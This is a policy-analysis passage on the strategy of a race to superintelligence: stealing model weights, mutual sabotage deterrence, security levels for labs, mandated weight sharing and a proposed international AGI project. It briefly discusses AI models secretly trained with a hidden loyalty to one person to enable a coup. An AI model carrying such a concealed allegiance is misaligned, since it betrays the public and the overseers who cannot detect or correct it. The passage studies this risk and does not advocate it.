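The table leaves out what the loser could gain from theft, though. If the loser can steal the winner's model, losing should be worth more than 0. If it were worth more than 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced. This strengthens their argument, but only for a country with enough chips and skilled people to use the stolen model, and a country that had stayed out of the race might have neither.

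### The choices of a rival that is far behind

A state facing a single leader can try to steal the leader's model, sabotage the project, bargain, or accept second place. Stealing suits a country like China, which has the compute to run many copies and the engineers to improve them. A state without those resources can still attempt sabotage. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it has no other way to compete.

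Bargaining is difficult because the leader has to promise how it will act at a time when nobody could enforce the promise. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores technical ways around this. One is to build limits into the technology. A promise never to strike first is hard to automate because a machine would have to determine what counts as a first strike. A limit on where a system may operate is easier because the system only has to detect its location. Another option is to have American AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure degrade automatically if there is credible evidence of a broken promise. The United States could secretly train new AI systems without this mechanism, so evidence of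 secret training would have to trigger it too.

Second place is easier to accept if the leader can't use its AI to disarm everyone else. Delaney notes that a country can disconnect the systems that control its nuclear weapons from outside networks, and that even a very advanced AI might struggle to disable every warhead. RAND researchers have made two proposals for making second place safer. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who builds AGI first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint and assurances over threats of preventive war.

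A state can negotiate with the AI leader while its spies try to steal the model, and its bargaining position improves if the leader believes the spies might succeed.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing this situation relies on sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. States watch one another's AI projects, and if one state appears to be making a bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage its project before it can finish. Knowing this deters each state from trying. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a regime of this kind as a possible default, in which the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

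Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. AI progress is gradual and harder to recognize as a trigger than a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect a leader to advance in steps too small to justify a response. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about as late as anyone could react. MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at activities outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or collecting them in large data centers.

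States also have to know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

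Even a well-timed attack might achieve little. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI reports that sabotage slowed both sides in tabletop exercises but that its analyst had yet to see it stop AI development. A leader that expects only a delay may decide to keep going. RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also object that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

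The threat may also be too dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney point to a 2018 American nuclear policy document, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If the Chinese government believed this, it might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague red lines can work, since nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. Finally, they argue that a state that continued its project under threat would have to spend heavily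 on protecting it, which would slow the project even if nobody attacked.

These replies make a stronger case that sabotage is likely than that it would keep the peace. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The combined probability is about 25%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that any such regime would probably be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous models without huge, visible data centers.

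### Would blocking theft make sabotage more likely?

Delaney lists theft among the reasons China might not attack. If China can still steal American models late in the race, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate it. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article who defended the deterrence proposal called stealing weights "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it also narrows the gap between the two countries.

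Better security could push a rival towards violence. Suppose a state puts the harm of being dominated at 100 units. Sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing this, but the state expects 30 units of harm from retaliation. If the state has no hope of stealing the finished model, sabotage prevents 50 units of expected harm, which is more than the 30 from retaliation, so it attacks. If it has a 50% chance of stealing the model, its expected harm without sabotage is only 50 units. Sabotage then prevents 25, which is less than the 30 from retaliation, so it waits. With these numbers, the state attacks whenever its chance of a successful theft is below 40%.

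If a state's own developers are close behind and it sees only a one-in-four chance of being dominated, sabotage saves it at most 12.5, so it doesn't attack even when theft is impossible. Blocking theft is therefore more likely to provoke an attack in a concentrated world than in a diffused one, unless research is moving so fast that a few months' lead seems enough for dominance.

Security that stops thieves also tends to stop covert saboteurs, because both need access to the same machines and people. A rival is then left with only the most visible and dangerous means of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would increase the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state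 with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

Delaney therefore suggests that people who favor deterrence might not want developers to reach RAND's fifth security level. The United States and the Soviet Union also chose to stay vulnerable in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defenses so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear exchange. Developers who stopped at the fourth level should still be protected against everything except the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

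But theft is an unreliable way to keep the peace. A victim that discovers it may strike back, as the United States does in *AI 2027*. And a leader that can't count on keeping its lead has less time for safety work, so theft may reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of losing control of AI. People who weigh those dangers differently will disagree about the fifth level. For those who would rather see the United States go ahead, Delaney recommends hardening its data centers, promising severe retaliation and trying to convince China that it has nothing to fear.

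### Could a theft make the world safer?

If the greatest danger is that one government or company will gain unchecked power, a theft that ends its monopoly might do some good. Theodore Hall, a young physicist who spied at Los Alamos, later wrote that in 1944 he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war, according to The Spokesman-Review. He also thought that countries should share atomic information, according to the Nuclear Museum.

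The Federation of American Scientists suggested in 1994 that some of the spies may have wanted to create a balance of terror quickly, to prevent a Western attack on the Soviet Union. It also noted that the West turned out to have little inclination to exploit its advantage. Hall couldn't have known this in 1944, and nobody can know what the United States would have done with a longer monopoly. But the history gives his argument little support, and a race to build hydrogen bombs followed.

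A monopoly on AI is more worrying than a monopoly on atomic bombs in at least one respect. Governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Atomic bombs do not remove that need, but sufficiently advanced AI might greatly reduce it. Hadshar and Davidson fear that a single project would make a coup easier, because nobody outside it would have comparable models and few independent experts would be able to detect that someone had secretly trained the AI to serve a particular person. This is the main reason they think merging Western projects would probably be a mistake.

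A foreign theft would be a poor remedy for that danger. If an American president used AI to seize power, a copy held by China might keep the president from dominating China, but it would do little for Americans. If the model had a secret loyalty, the copy would probably have it too. An insider who published the weights would give a copy to the president's opponents, but also to every criminal group with enough chips to run it.

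The thief may also be no more accountable than the victim. Theft gives a model to whoever is best at stealing, and that skill has nothing to do with how carefully they will use it or whether anyone can vote them out. There could then be two unaccountable powers instead of one, each afraid to slow down because of the other. Theft is most likely to help if the monopolist is already abusing its position and the thief is cautious, but a spy would have to judge both before copying the weights and could not take the copy back if wrong.

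### Lowering the stakes by sharing

A leader could limit its own power by deliberately sharing its model. Unlike theft, this lets someone choose who gets the model and on what terms. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading project to sell other AGI projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, so doubling training efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

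If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold every year, the models it sold would be about a year old. If research accelerated until the same growth took a month, they would be a month old. This makes the compute-based rule considerably better than one that let the leader keep each model private for a year, because a year's lead could become enormous if AI sped up research. But the compute-based rule would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to know about the leader's unreleased models.

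Sharing also changes what a thief can gain. If a competitor 18 months behind the leader can buy a year-old model, stealing the leader's best model would gain it 12 months instead of 18. But each sale creates another place to steal from. A criminal group 20 months behind could gain 8 months by stealing the year-old model from a careless buyer. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a milder rule that would require the leader to offer cheap access, through its own service, to models nearly as good as its best. This would create no new copies, but buyers would depend on the leader not to cut them off.

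Selling weights to other Western projects would do little to reassure China. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project, led by the United States and eight allies, that would also benefit countries outside it, giving them less reason to steal weights, spy or race. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, and the remaining 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population.

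Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a country in good standing must not train very large models without permission or carry out cyberattacks against members. In return, it gets a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that breaks the rules loses all of this, along with any trade in AI products.

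The money alone would probably not satisfy China. With about a sixth of the world's people, it would get a little under 1% of the equity if every country qualified, although it could buy more by joining. The promise about sovereignty matters more, but China would have to trust it. The project would split the encrypted weights among the founders and give each a switch to shut down its data centers. Those measures would stop the United States from taking over the project by itself, but all the other founders are American allies.

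The penalty for stealing also depends on the theft being noticed, and Dean's poll suggests that a theft could easily go unnoticed for a month. A state that expected to escape detection could steal the weights and keep collecting its share of the profits.
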